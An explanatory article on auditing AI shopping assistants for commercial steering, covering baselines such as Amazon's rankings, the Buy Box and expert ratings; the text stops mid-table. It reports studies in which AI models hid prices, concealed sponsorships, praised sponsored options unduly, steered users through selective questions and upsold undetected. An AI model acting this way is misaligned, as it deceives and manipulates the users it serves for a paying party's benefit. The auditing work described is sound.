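# How to audit an AI assistant that recommends one option instead of a ranked list

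## What an auditor can see when an assistant names one option

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Alexa for Shopping help people decide what to buy, and some can carry out the purchase. A user describes a need in ordinary words, and the assistant searches, compares products and often recommends just one. Requests for product and service recommendations made up roughly 2% of ChatGPT conversations in the largest published measurement from 2025. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure as a sign of how common such advice has become. The companies that run assistants, here called operators, earn money from some of the sellers whose products the assistants recommend.

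An outside auditor who wants to know whether that money sways the recommendations usually can't see the operator's code, instructions or logs. The auditor therefore has to run a black-box audit, which means sending requests and studying the replies. How much the auditor can learn depends on the form of the replies.

### From a results page to a filled cart

Suspicions of this kind are older than AI. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the United States booked flights through SABRE, American Airlines' computer system, which also listed rivals' flights. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) recounts how American's staff noticed that agents tended to take the first flight on the screen, and then picked sorting criteria that favored American's own flights. Travel agents and competitors caught on because they could see on the screen that the top result was often an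 American flight much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board required reservation systems to disclose their sorting criteria and the weight of each one.

An online shop's results page leaves similar evidence. *Antitrust, Amazon, and Algorithmic Auditing* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon mixes organic results, which an algorithm selects based on past customer behaviour, with sponsored results, for which sellers bid in auctions. It also describes how Amazon shows some of its own products in the sponsored slots. An auditor who saves the page has a record of the products Amazon ranked lower as well as the top result, with their order, labels, prices and ratings. When several sellers offer the same item, an algorithm puts one of them in the "Buy Box" on the product page as the default, but a separate page lists the others.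 Shoppers who use the voice assistant Alexa get far less information, because a listener can take in only so much.

A chatbot's prose answer shows an auditor only some of the options the system could have chosen. When a user asks which phone has the best camera, Google's AI Overview (the generated summary in its search results) names the Oppo Find X9 Ultra, while ChatGPT replies "my pick right now is" an iPhone 17 Pro Max, using the first person as it does in most of its product answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who collected these examples, saved the page as the user sees it, a screenshot, and the network traffic between browser and operator. The traffic contained some of the search activity and the data behind ChatGPT's product displays, which is more than a shopper sees but far less than the candidate set, meaning all the options the system could have chosen for that request.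 Many answers mention other products, often one per category, but don't rank them, and a product that the assistant never retrieved does not show up in the saved data. The recommended products also often change when the same question is asked again, so a saved answer is only one of several the assistant might give.

*Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes "assistance", in which the AI suggests a shortlist and the consumer chooses, from "delegation", in which an agent selects the product and the consumer only approves the purchase. Amazon's Alexa for Shopping can build a cart and handle routine purchases, and Meta's Muse can buy with the user's consent. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet, a payment tool for agents, on 13 November 2026. Before confirming, the user sees the seller, the items, the total and the chosen card, according to InternetUA's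 *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. These details describe only the selected purchase, so a copy of the screen won't show an auditor which options the agent rejected.

### Why labels and positions stop working

Auditors of ranked lists can check how high favoured items rank and whether paid items are labelled "sponsored". When an assistant names only one option, that option always ranks first, and auditors have no lower-ranked items to compare it with.

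The label fails for a different reason. It is meant to distinguish a paid item from the unpaid items around it, and assistants attach it to advertisements beside the answer. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, reviewed the operators' official documents as of May 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot placed ads below the reply, and Google placed them above, below or, in some markets, within its AI Overviews. OpenAI states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. That may well be true, but the lack of a label on the recommended product is not evidence for it, because a product inside the answer would carry no label either way.

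An agent's user may never see the label on a paid result. Agents call outside services through connectors, many of which follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard, and some connectors include paid items in their results. *Ads for Agents* (2026) notes that such an ad reaches the user only through the model, which may not disclose that it is an ad. The survey found sponsored or affiliate content in the query results of 226 public MCP servers.

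How a model reacts to a label is hard to predict, so an auditor who finds one in the agent's inputs still does not know whether it made the agent more or less likely to choose the product. In a simulated shop in *CAVEAT* (2026), a test of shopping agents, moving an inferior product into a slot labelled as sponsored raised its purchases from 0 to 48 of 60 runs. Qiu and Mei cite experiments by Allouah and colleagues that found the opposite effect: agents penalized items labelled "sponsored" and favoured those the platform itself endorsed.

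### Where the money comes from

Advertising is the most visible incentive. OpenAI extended ads in ChatGPT to 31 European markets in August 2026, and OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published that September, announced tests of "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking an ad. A second incentive is commission, which the operator earns when a sale goes through. A third is the operator's own products. Amazon, for example, is the only seller of its own-brand goods on its site. In Guo and colleagues' model of a retail platform, the platform earns commission only on the products it hosts, so an agent that sends a shopper to an outside seller can cost its operator money. Licensing deals work more indirectly, by affecting which sources an assistant can read. OpenAI and Google both have agreements for real-time access to Reddit, and OpenAI has one with the publisher Axel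 Springer that covers Politico and Business Insider.

When an assistant's maker earns commission, it can be hard to tell whether a recommendation serves the user or the company. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) launched Instant Checkout, which let users buy inside the chat while merchants paid a small fee on each completed purchase. OpenAI said that the fee did not influence product results. On the same page, it listed whether a merchant had Instant Checkout enabled among the factors for ranking merchants that sell the same product, "to optimize the user experience". Quicker checkout is convenient for users, but it also earned OpenAI its fee, and an outsider could not tell from a single answer which of these explained a merchant's ranking. These arrangements change quickly. TechInformed's *OpenAI refocuses ChatGPT shopping on discovery* reported that by March 2026 the company had moved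 its emphasis to browsing and side-by-side comparison, and eight months later the Wallet returned the emphasis to purchases. An audit therefore needs to record its date and who was paying whom at the time.

### Defining steering

A motive proves nothing about the answers. Steering is the effect an auditor looks for, a systematic shift of choices towards options that benefit the operator or someone paying it, where the user's needs do not explain the shift. Call those options the favoured group, F, and write

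P(F | r, u, C, i)

for the probability that the assistant's choice falls in F, given the request r, the user u, the candidate set C and the incentive i. Steering, S, is the change in that probability when only the incentive changes:

S = P(F | r, u, C, i = on) − P(F | r, u, C, i = off)

Qiu and Mei define commercial influence in the same way for a single product, as the probability that the system recommends it under a commercial intervention minus the probability without one. Their notation uses the "do" operator from causal statistics, which marks a condition that someone sets rather than one already in place. Firms that pay for promotion may be larger or better known than firms that do not, so an auditor who simply compared the two groups would count those differences as steering.

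The formula also holds less fixed than it might seem. C is everything the system could have chosen, not just the products it retrieved. An auditor who starts from the retrieved shortlist will miss any effect money has on retrieval. The questions an assistant asks and the tools it calls aren't held fixed either, because they come after the request and the incentive can influence the recommendation through any of them.

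Suppose an assistant recommends one pair of headphones from ten comparable pairs, two of which come from firms that pay the operator. A chooser with no preference among the ten would name a paying firm's pair 20% of the time. If the assistant names one in 35% of conversations, its rate is 15 percentage points higher. S equals 15 points only if the same assistant would have named one of those two pairs 20% of the time without the payments.

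Payment might not have raised the two firms' share. They could be famous brands, which assistants seem to favor anyway. In a shopping experiment with ChatGPT and Gemini, Zac and Gal found that conversational assistants shift attention from best sellers towards established and often more expensive brands. If fame alone takes the two firms to 35%, their share is the same with and without payment, and S is zero. Shoppers may still be overpaying, but not because of the operator's deals.

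Ordinary errors also cancel in the subtraction, because an assistant that misreads battery life or recommends a discontinued model does so whether or not anyone pays. The errors don't cancel if the assistant overlooks flaws more often in the products of firms that pay.

It is harder to rule out that the assistant chose a product because it suits the user. If this user wants the longest battery life and a paying firm's headphones have it, the assistant should recommend them. The formula accounts for this by holding u fixed, but an auditor seldom knows what a user wants. Dash and colleagues faced the same problem on Amazon, where a design that appears to nudge customers towards affiliated products might reflect discrimination against independent sellers or customers' preference for those products.

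S also doesn't measure harm to the user. With ten equally good pairs, a shift towards the paying firms takes sales from the other eight firms without harming the buyer. Sandvig and colleagues cite a similar case from search, in which the researcher Benjamin Edelman found in 2010 that Google listed its own Google Health first for health-related keywords. The Mayo Clinic's page and Google's might have served a user equally well, but the practice harmed Google's competitors.

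Sellers can produce the same lopsided pattern without the operator's cooperation, by writing product descriptions or web pages that exploit an assistant's tendencies. Qiu and Mei distinguish this from paid advertising and from operators favouring their own products because the remedies differ: platform security for manipulation by outsiders, disclosure for ads, and antitrust enforcement for self-preference. Connectors complicate this further, because the party that profits from a pick may be neither the assistant's operator nor the product's maker. Of 52 ad-serving software packages in *Ads for Agents*, 48 carried the affiliate identifier of the connector's own operator.

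### Steering by omission and by wording

An assistant can favour a product without ranking it first, by leaving out a rival, the price or a flaw. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) described seven situations in which the interests of user and operator diverge, and tested them on a flight-booking assistant. The operator's hidden instructions suggested, but did not require, that the model prioritise airlines that paid commission, whose flights cost substantially more. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a preference for well-known airlines would not be mistaken for steering towards sponsors.

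The models rarely lied outright about the flights. Some hid prices when comparing them would have hurt the sponsor, and Claude 4.5 Opus failed to disclose the sponsorship in 98% of the relevant cases. Grok 4.1 described the sponsored option in disproportionately positive terms 96% of the time. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages will go out of date sooner than the list of things to look for.

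The formula does not measure changes in wording. If an assistant recommends a paying firm's headphones both with and without the incentive, but praises them more strongly with it, S is zero because the recommendation has not changed. To measure the difference, the auditor has to code the assistant's language or use the user's eventual purchase as the outcome. Zac and Gal had one version of ChatGPT steer shoppers towards more expensive clothes, and it asked a participant who wanted a black T-shirt "why not invest just a bit more". Participants did not detect the manipulation.

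An assistant can omit options before it makes a recommendation that an auditor could inspect. An agent that books a trip through Expedia and never calls Booking.com has excluded everything that only Booking.com offers. Qiu and Mei consider this exclusion more complete than search engine bias, where a demoted competitor can still appear lower in the results.

The questions an assistant asks can have a similar effect. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), one AI model questioned a simulated shopper, and a separate model, which had no information about any sponsorship, made the recommendation. One example used two pairs of headphones. Pair A was far better on one attribute, pair B was far better on comfort, and the two tied on battery life. Asked whether comfort or battery life mattered more, two shoppers with different tastes both truthfully answered "comfort".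 One cared about comfort above all, but the other cared most about the attribute that nobody had mentioned, so A was clearly the better buy for that shopper. A fixed statistical recommender picked B for both. The two transcripts are identical, so an auditor who had them could not tell which shopper had been badly served.

Li also measured S fairly directly. Across 40 test cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions, and 70% when the questioner was told to ask about the sponsor's strength and skip the rival's. An auditor could not detect this shift from the final choice alone. A milder instruction, which told the questioner that the platform benefited from one product but that it should stay helpful, changed no choices. Because the shoppers were simulated and the harmful instruction was explicit, the result shows that questions can steer a recommendation,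 but not how often commercial assistants use them this way.

### Five ways to audit from Sandvig and colleagues

The method for testing such suspicions comes from research on discrimination. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial bias in housing. In the best-known later version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues applied the idea to online platforms in 2014 and described five audit designs.

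| Design | What the auditor does | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Obtains the algorithm and inspects it | Companies keep it secret; reading it seldom reveals how it treats real data |
| User survey ("noninvasive user audit") | Asks users what they saw, or collects their searches and results with consent | Faulty memories, unrepresentative samples, no random assignment |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated queries by script and saves the results | No random assignment; possible breach of terms of service and of US computer-crime law |
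| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as particular kinds of user | Deception, and the same legal risks |
| Crowdsourced audit | Pays or recruits many people to send set requests | Cost; ethical questions if testers feed in false data |

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, largely because a human tester was less likely than a script to break the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later listed all five designs for regulators and added a sixth, the API audit, which queries a system through the programming interface operators offer developers.

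Single-option answers change how useful these designs are. A code audit might become more useful, since a commercial preference can be written in a few lines of plain-language instructions, as it was in Wu and colleagues' flight test, though preferences learned in training would be no easier to read than before. A scraping audit loses much of its value because a saved answer may hold a single name, so the auditor needs many answers to learn what one results page, with dozens of products in order, used to show. Sock puppets and recruited testers let the auditor vary u, the user, while keeping the request the same. None of the designs lets an outsider control i, because the operator and the firms that pay it decide when a commission starts or stops.

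## Choosing what to compare the single choice with

An auditor can learn how often an assistant names a paying firm's headphones by asking it the same question many times. It is much harder to learn how often the assistant would name them if nobody paid. Sometimes the auditor can observe both rates by changing the incentive, or by testing the assistant before and after it changes. Otherwise, the auditor needs a standard of comparison to stand in for what the assistant would have chosen without the incentive.

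The law doesn't supply a baseline for the comparison. The European Union's Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to rank their own products more favourably than "similar" products from other firms, but researchers still disagree about how to measure similarity. Dash and colleagues doubt that a neutral design always exists to compare with. Amazon, for example, shows shoppers how many ratings each seller has, which helps big sellers, including Amazon's affiliates, but hiding the number would help small ones. Asking shoppers what they want doesn't fully settle which baseline to use either, because their preferences form partly in response to the design.

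An auditor can still choose a standard and state the assumptions behind it. The main candidates are the operator's ranked list, the attributes of the options, outcomes for users, expert ratings and other assistants' recommendations.

### The operator's own ranked list

Some operators run an ordinary search page alongside the assistant. If the page ranks one product first and the assistant picks another for the same request, the operator's two systems give conflicting answers about what suits the shopper. *Alexa, in you, I trust!* (Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) used this comparison to audit Amazon's voice assistant in India.

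The researchers expanded the 100 most-searched keywords on Amazon into 1,000 product queries, using autocomplete suggestions and product pages. For each query, text-to-speech software said "Alexa, buy me a…" to an Echo Dot. At the same moment, a script ran the same search on Amazon's Indian website, using the same account and delivery address. Alexa named one product and its price, usually gave a reason, and put the product in the cart. The researchers then looked up that product's rank in the desktop results, excluding sponsored ones.

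Alexa picked the top desktop result in 32% of the queries. In the other 68%, Amazon's search ranked at least one product as more relevant than Alexa's choice for the same shopper at the same time.

The reasons Alexa gave didn't help shoppers notice this. It introduced 251 of the products as "a top result", which 62 of 100 surveyed shoppers took to mean the first result. Fewer than 19% of those products were first, and 66 weren't on the first page. Alexa introduced another 662 as "Amazon's Choice", a label Amazon says highlights highly rated, well-priced products. All 662 had at least four stars, but only 23% were among the five cheapest on the page.

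A lower-ranked product might still suit shoppers better, so the researchers ran a second survey with the same 100 people. They took 30 queries for which Alexa's pick differed from the top desktop result, and showed each person both products for ten of them, with titles, prices, average ratings and numbers of ratings. People preferred the desktop result in 732 of the 1,000 judgments, or 73%. A clear majority preferred the desktop result for 22 of the 30 queries and Alexa's pick for two, and the other six were close. If those 30 queries were typical of the mismatches, shoppers would have preferred the top desktop result in about half of all requests (73% of the 68% where the two differed).

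All the data behind these figures came from one account, with a Prime membership, at one address. The researchers repeated 100 of the queries 14 times over two weeks and got a similar match rate, 35%, so random changes in the results don't explain the gap. But the repeats can't show what Alexa would have recommended to a shopper without Prime or with a different purchase history. The account's order history may have affected the results, since Alexa sometimes gave it as the reason for a pick.

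The desktop ranking is a bigger problem, because it is commercial too. Comparing the favoured group's share of Alexa's picks with its share of top desktop results gives, at best,

steering by the assistant − steering in the list.

If the assistant and the search ranking both favour Amazon's brands by 15 percentage points, the difference between them is zero. Excluding sponsored results removes labelled advertising but not any preference built into the organic ranking. Dash and colleagues cite a 2021 Reuters investigation that reported, based on internal documents, that Amazon had rigged search results in India to promote its own brands. Amazon has consistently denied favouring itself.

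A list and a single answer also serve different purposes. A shopper will scan several results, so a search page can put an unusual product first. A product that goes straight into the cart should perhaps be a safe choice that ships quickly and is rarely returned. The 68% figure also doesn't distinguish products ranked just below the top result from those ranked far below it. Of the "Amazon's Choice" products, 74% came from the top five desktop results.

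The same study shows how much the verdict depends on which list the auditor uses. The researchers scored each pick by the attention it would have lost in a ranked list, assuming that each position gets 65% of the attention of the one above it. The score for a product in position r is

1 − 0.65^(r − 1),

which is 0 for the first position, 0.35 for the second and 0.88 for the sixth. Alexa's picks averaged 0.52 when the researchers used Amazon's relevance ranking, 0.79 when they sorted the results by customer rating, and 0.87 when they sorted them by price. The picks were identical in all three calculations. Few products are the most relevant, the best rated and the cheapest at once, so almost any chooser would score badly on at least one of these lists.

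Most importantly for an audit of steering, the study did not test who benefited. In one of its sample transcripts, Alexa adds an AmazonBasics hiking backpack to the cart as "Amazon's Choice", but a single example can't show how often this happens. The study found that Alexa and the website often disagree, and that shoppers mostly side with the website when they do. To look for steering, an auditor would also have to compare brands' shares of the top desktop results with their shares of Alexa's picks. If Amazon's brands made up 10% of top desktop results and 25% of Alexa's picks, that would be evidence that the assistant favours them more than the website does.

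This standard is also unavailable for many assistants. An operator that runs no shop or search page has no ranked list to compare with.

### Observable attributes and the Buy Box

Without a list, the auditor can compare the options themselves. If two offers are alike in everything that matters to shoppers and the assistant keeps choosing the one from the favoured group, an innocent explanation is less plausible. Economists call this attribute-based test "conditioning on observables".

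Amazon's choice of a default seller for the Buy Box suits this test unusually well. Every seller offers the same product, so only the price, the delivery and the seller's record differ. The Buy Box also resembles a single-option answer because more than 80% of Amazon's sales go through it, but an auditor can still see the offers Amazon didn't choose.

Dash, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Nudges toward Related Sellers on E-commerce Marketplaces*, recorded more than 75,000 contests for the Buy Box over two weeks in four countries. Amazon cannot legally sell directly in India, so they instead counted two large sellers there in which it held a stake. They then showed 200 shoppers, 50 per country, competing offers for 60 of the products and asked which they would buy.

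| Marketplace | Contests Amazon won, of those it entered | Amazon's wins without the lowest price | Rival sellers that won at least once | Survey choices that went to Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 87.7% | 29.2% | 11.0% | 54.3% |
| United States | 86.1% | 26.4% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Germany | 85.4% | 13.9% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| France | 80.0% | 12.5% | 26.2% | 28.5% |

Price accounts for much of Amazon's success. In 71% to 88% of its wins, depending on the country, Amazon had the lowest price including delivery. The other wins are suspicious because a rival was cheaper and Amazon still won.

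The survey was meant to test whether customers prefer Amazon for reasons that the data don't record, such as easy returns or a reputation for honesty. Amazon has told US lawmakers that the algorithm predicts what customers prefer and does not consider profitability. Across the four countries, people chose Amazon's offer 31% of the time, but the algorithm had given Amazon the Buy Box for the same products more than 80% of the time.

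That gap does not by itself show favoritism, because the two percentages measure different things. An algorithm that must pick one default for everyone pleases the most people by always picking the most popular offer. If 40% of shoppers prefer Amazon and 20% prefer each of three rivals, the ideal default is Amazon in 100% of contests, even though most shoppers would rather buy elsewhere. In the survey, each shopper saw four offers, so an even split would have been 25% each. Amazon fell below that in the United States and Germany, which means that a rival was more popular for at least some products. In India, Amazon's sellers got more than half of the choices, so they may well have been the right default. Likewise, if an assistant always names the same phone, that consistency is not evidence of steering, even if many users would prefer another phone.

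The survey also covered only products for which Amazon had won without offering the lowest price, so we can't use it to infer how shoppers would choose across all the contests.

Some of the respondents' reasons support Amazon's defence. In the United States, Germany and France, between 20% and 28% of respondents mentioned Amazon by name when explaining their choices, often because they trusted it. An auditor has to decide whether such trust is a legitimate reason for a choice or part of the advantage under investigation.

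The recorded attributes can be skewed. When a customer complains about the delivery of an order that Amazon handled, Amazon may strike through the complaint and leave it out of the seller's rating. Sellers who arrange their own delivery don't get this protection. Dash and colleagues collected over four million reviews and found that Amazon had struck through 56% to 82% of the low ratings of sellers who used its warehouses and delivery. One of the Indian sellers in which Amazon had a stake had 87% positive feedback, which fell to 61% when the researchers restored the excluded reviews.

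Amazon can argue that a seller shouldn't be held responsible for Amazon's late delivery, but the buyer still gets the parcel late. The policy also means that auditors who use the published ratings in an attribute-based test will count part of Amazon's advantage as merit. Dash and colleagues report that when they showed Indian shoppers the corrected ratings, the share choosing Amazon's affiliated sellers dropped from 54% to 29%.

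### Jürgensmeier and Skiera's measurement of self-preferencing

*Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (Jürgensmeier and Skiera, 2024) used a more elaborate attribute-based test and reached a very different conclusion about whether Amazon's search results favour the products that Amazon sells. The study used more than a million daily observations from Germany, France and the United Kingdom between May 2020 and January 2021. It measured each product's visibility by combining its positions across a million keyword searches, giving more weight to popular searches and to positions that people often click.

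In their first study they compared each product with itself. Amazon and outside sellers take turns in the Buy Box, so the researchers could ask whether a product became more visible in search on the days when Amazon held it. Their model was, in outline,

expected visibility = exp(δ·Amazon + weighted attributes + product effect + date effect),

where "Amazon" is 1 on the days Amazon holds the Buy Box and 0 otherwise. The attributes were price, sales rank, number of reviews, product rating, seller rating and fast Prime delivery. Whatever advantage those cannot explain ends up in δ.

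Best-selling products were on average 11% more visible in Germany, 22% more visible in France and 39% more visible in the United Kingdom when Amazon was the seller. After the adjustment, the estimates were 4.3%, 4.9% and −4.0%. The French estimate was the only statistically significant one across all eight samples. Even if Amazon showed no favouritism, eight independent samples would produce at least one such result by chance about a third of the time.

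In a second study, the researchers compared 749 Amazon Basics products with similar own-brand products from other sellers. Amazon's were 46% to 50% less visible than their attributes would predict. Jürgensmeier and Skiera suggest that Amazon may hold back its most recognisable brand in the organic results to avoid looking biased. It may compensate through advertising, where Amazon Basics products were 2.9 times as visible as their competitors. They stress that this is conjecture, but the possibility is a good reason not to clear an operator after examining only one part of its service.

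These findings don't contradict the Buy Box audits, because Jürgensmeier and Skiera took the holder of the Buy Box as given. They studied how search treated the product, not whether Amazon deserved to hold the Buy Box.

The results depend heavily on which attributes the researchers allowed to justify a good position. They took their list from Amazon's own disclosures under an EU transparency rule and checked it in a survey of 300 British shoppers. Price influenced 86% of them and product reviews 80%, while only 9% cared who the seller was. This procedure is sensible, but sales and reviews may be results of favouring as well as reasons for a high rank. If Amazon promoted its own products last year, they would have more sales and reviews this year, and the model would count both as merit. In the raw data, Amazon Basics products were only about 10% less visible than their competitors. After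 adjustment, the gap grew to nearly 50%, largely because the model predicted much higher visibility for them based on their better sales ranks and 4.5 times as many reviews. If past favouring produced some of those sales and reviews, the adjusted figure understates the favouring.

Unrecorded attributes can mislead an audit in either direction. If Amazon's offers had an unrecorded strength, a fair ranking would look biased. An unrecorded weakness would make a biased ranking look fair, because Amazon's products would seem to deserve more visibility than they do. Jürgensmeier and Skiera consider such a weakness unlikely, given Amazon's reputation for service.

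These researchers had a catalogue, but the products an AI assistant chooses from are mostly hidden, so an auditor has to list plausible products and hope that the assistant considered them. A language model can also respond to review text, brand names and the style of a product description, none of which appears in a table of prices and ratings.

### Outcomes for users

An auditor who can't list every relevant attribute can look at results instead, and ask whether the favoured options turn out worse. Reimers and Waldfogel (2023), in *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, derive this outcome-based test and the attribute-based test from one model of a ranked list. A shopper's utility from product j is

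u = δ_j + γ·r_j + ε,

where δ_j is the product's appeal wherever it stands, r_j is its position, γ is the effect of position (negative, because shoppers pay less attention further down) and ε is the shopper's own taste. The platform sorts products by an index,

I_j = κ₁·ln(p_j) + κ₂·δ_j + ψ·F_j,

where p_j is the price and F_j is 1 for favoured products and 0 for the rest. (The published index also has an error term.) If κ₁ and ψ are zero, the platform sorts by appeal alone, which is best for shoppers. If κ₁ equals κ₂ and ψ is zero, it sorts by expected revenue, which is best for sellers as a group. In between, one side gains at the other's expense. Bias means that ψ is not zero. The platform then moves products up or down for a reason unrelated to appeal or revenue, and a different ranking could make shoppers or sellers better off without hurting the other side.

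This definition excludes something that many users would call steering. In this model, bias arises when some products bring the platform a larger percentage of the sale than others. A platform that takes 10% of every sale earns more from expensive products, but it can push them without counting as biased. An auditor who is worried about upselling in general also needs to compare prices.

The attribute-based test follows from the index. The researcher estimates

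r_j = λ·X_j + α·p_j + ψ·F_j + error,

where X_j stands for the recorded attributes, and checks whether favoured products rank better than X and p can explain. In the outcome-based test, the researcher compares products that the platform put in the same position:

ln(q_j) = μ_r + α·ln(p_j) + β·F_j + error.

Here q_j is the quantity sold and μ_r is the typical level of sales at position r. A negative β means favoured products sell less than other products in equally good positions. If Amazon's ebooks in fifth place sell half as many copies as other publishers' ebooks in fifth place at the same price, Amazon has probably moved weaker books up to that spot. The researcher doesn't need to know what makes a book appealing, because the sales reflect it.

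In a revised version of the paper, Reimers and Waldfogel (2024) simulated markets in which the platform knew things about the products that the researcher did not. Over a wide range of conditions, the attribute-based test gave the right answer in 78% of cases and the outcome-based test in 98%. When the true bias was small, the attribute-based test found a significant bias in the wrong direction 29% of the time. The outcome-based test never did, although it sometimes missed a small bias. The simulation assumed that a good position boosts favoured and other products equally, which helped the outcome-based test.

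In real data from Amazon's daily page of about 50 discounted ebooks, both tests indicated that Amazon favoured titles from its own publishing arm, but they differed widely on how much. The attribute-based test found those titles about 5 places too high, while the outcome-based test put the figure at about 43. The sales figures were estimates, and may be less accurate for Amazon's titles, because subscribers could also borrow nearly all of them. Still, these books had about half the estimated sales of others in the same position, which suggests that an operator's own products can have hidden weaknesses.

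For Spotify, the tests disagreed even about the direction of the bias. The major record labels own part of the company, so Reimers and Waldfogel asked whether its New Music Friday playlists favoured their songs. Major-label songs stood 1.2 places too high when judged by attributes such as the artist's past popularity and the song's tempo, but 4.2 places too low when judged by how often people streamed them. The attribute-based test may be wrong because the songs had an appeal that the recorded attributes missed, or the outcome-based test may be wrong because the labels' marketing outside Spotify brought in listeners whatever the song's position. Jürgensmeier and Skiera warn that an outcome-based test needs to account for anything that affects sales other than through the recommendation.

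### Why outcomes are harder to use when only one option appears

Even the book in twentieth place on a ranked list sells a few copies, so an auditor can observe an outcome for every listed product. When an assistant recommends one pair of headphones out of ten, the other nine get no sales from that conversation. The auditor wants to know how satisfied the user would have been with the pair an unsteered assistant would have named, but no one observes this.

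It is tempting to compare users who received favoured products with users who received others, but the comparison can fail badly. Suppose that 100 people ask for headphones and 35 are told to buy a paying firm's pair. For 20 of the 35, that pair really was the best match, and 95% of them end up satisfied. The other 15 got it only because the firm paid, and 60% of them are satisfied, when 80% would have been with the pair they would otherwise have got. Of the 65 people who were sent to other brands, 80% are satisfied. The average among the 35 is

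(20 × 95% + 15 × 60%) ÷ 35 = 80%.

The two groups look equally happy, although the payment left 15 people with a worse product. On a ranked list, comparing products shown in the same position reduces this problem, because the platform gave those products similar scores. A single-option answer has only one position, so products that won clearly are grouped with products that barely won.

An outside auditor can fill in some of the missing outcomes by showing people both the assistant's pick and an alternative, as the Alexa researchers did. But those participants judged products they didn't need from a few lines of information. Letting people use both products for a month would be more convincing but far more expensive.

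Haupt, in *The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision*, nevertheless argues for building the definition of favouring around outcomes, and extends it to AI agents. Haupt's starting point is that a rule against taking ownership into account would be too strict. If Amazon's own delivery is more reliable, shoppers benefit when the ranking reflects that. Haupt therefore allows ownership to affect a choice in only one way, through a prediction of how the user will respond. In symbols,

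A ⊥ R | Y′,

which means that once the prediction Y′ is known, the operator's action R must not depend any further on A, the option's affiliation with the operator. The prediction has to be calibrated. For each possible action, it must equal the average result that would follow if the operator really took that action.

For an agent, R covers the whole plan, including which merchants it considers, which pages it opens, what it summarises and what it puts in the cart, so the definition also covers rivals that the agent excludes early on. Haupt also points out that favouring at any one stage counts as favouring overall, so an operator can't offset a biased recommendation with a fair search page.

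The definition places most of the burden of proof on the operator, who would have to disclose its predictions, ranking policy and records of what users did. Ideally, it would also show randomly chosen options to a tiny share of users to reveal outcomes that are otherwise missing. An outside auditor can't get this information or run this experiment without the operator.

Clicks and purchases, the outcomes Haupt suggests, are also less convincing for assistants than for lists, because a persuasive assistant can raise both without helping anyone. If it talks a user into an expensive T-shirt, an audit based on purchases would count the sale as a success and the prediction of that sale as a legitimate reason to recommend the shirt. Returns, complaints, the price paid for an equivalent product or satisfaction some weeks later would be better outcomes for an assistant, because they depend less on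 the sales pitch.

### Expert ratings

Consumer organisations and specialist reviewers test products and publish scores, so the auditor can compare the assistant's choice with a judgment that doesn't come from the operator. The simplest way to use these scores is to count how often the assistant recommends a product that testers rated highly, and to check whether it recommends lower-rated products more often when they belong to the favoured group.

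Comparing the assistant's choice with product testers' scores assumes that the testers and the user want the same things. A laboratory might give most weight to sound quality, while the user asked for headphones durable enough for the gym. Testers also cover only part of the market, and their scores go out of date as prices change and new models appear. An assistant that recommends an untested product may have found a better one.

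Review sites also may not be independent of sellers or of the assistant. Many earn affiliate commissions on the products they recommend. The assistant may have had access to their reviews, in training or through a licensing deal with the publisher, and close agreement might then show only that it repeats them.

Expert ratings are more useful when the auditor doesn't have to weigh one quality against another. If headphones A beat headphones B on every quality the testers measured and cost no more, no weighting of those qualities can justify recommending B. Assistants make mistakes, so a few such recommendations prove little. The auditor should compare how often the assistant recommends the inferior product when it comes from a firm that pays with how often it does so when it comes from another firm, using pairs with about the same difference in quality. Random mistakes should benefit both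 groups about equally, so they are a poor explanation if most of the errors benefit the firms that pay.

### Other assistants

An auditor can also put the same request to several assistants and look for one that stands out. This is cheap and needs no theory of what makes a good product, but a difference between two assistants has several possible sources. Let b be the share of answers that would go to the favoured group without any payment, and S the steering. The gap between assistants 1 and 2 is

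(b₁ − b₂) + (S₁ − S₂).

The difference between two assistants' choices equals the steering by assistant 1 only if both would make the same choices without payment and assistant 2 isn't steered. Neither condition is safe to assume. Two assistants may use different search indexes and product feeds, so their unpaid choices can differ widely. For example, Google's AI Overview and ChatGPT can recommend different camera phones even when payment has influenced neither.

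Agreement among assistants doesn't show that their recommendation is unbiased, because comparing them won't reveal a bias they all share. Assistants learn from overlapping texts and seem to favor established brands, and their operators may earn commission from the same sellers.

The comparison is more informative when the operators have opposite interests. Suppose assistant 1's operator earns commission from hotel chain X, and assistant 2's operator earns it from chain Y. For the same set of trips, assistant 1 recommends X in 40% of conversations and Y in 20%, while assistant 2 recommends X in 25% and Y in 35%. The chains' fame can't explain the reversal, because it is the same for both assistants. Differences in the hotel data the assistants receive could still explain it, so the auditor would need to check whether both assistants can find both chains.

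### Matching the standard to the claim

An auditor should decide what the audit is supposed to show before collecting any answers. The verdicts on Alexa and Spotify depended heavily on the measure used, so someone who tries several standards and reports only the most striking result can make almost any assistant look biased. The table gives the strongest conclusion each standard can support without further evidence about the incentive.

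| Standard of comparison | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's own ranked list | For the same request, the assistant chooses favoured options more often than the operator's list puts them first | Whether the list is steered too, and whether a single answer should follow it |
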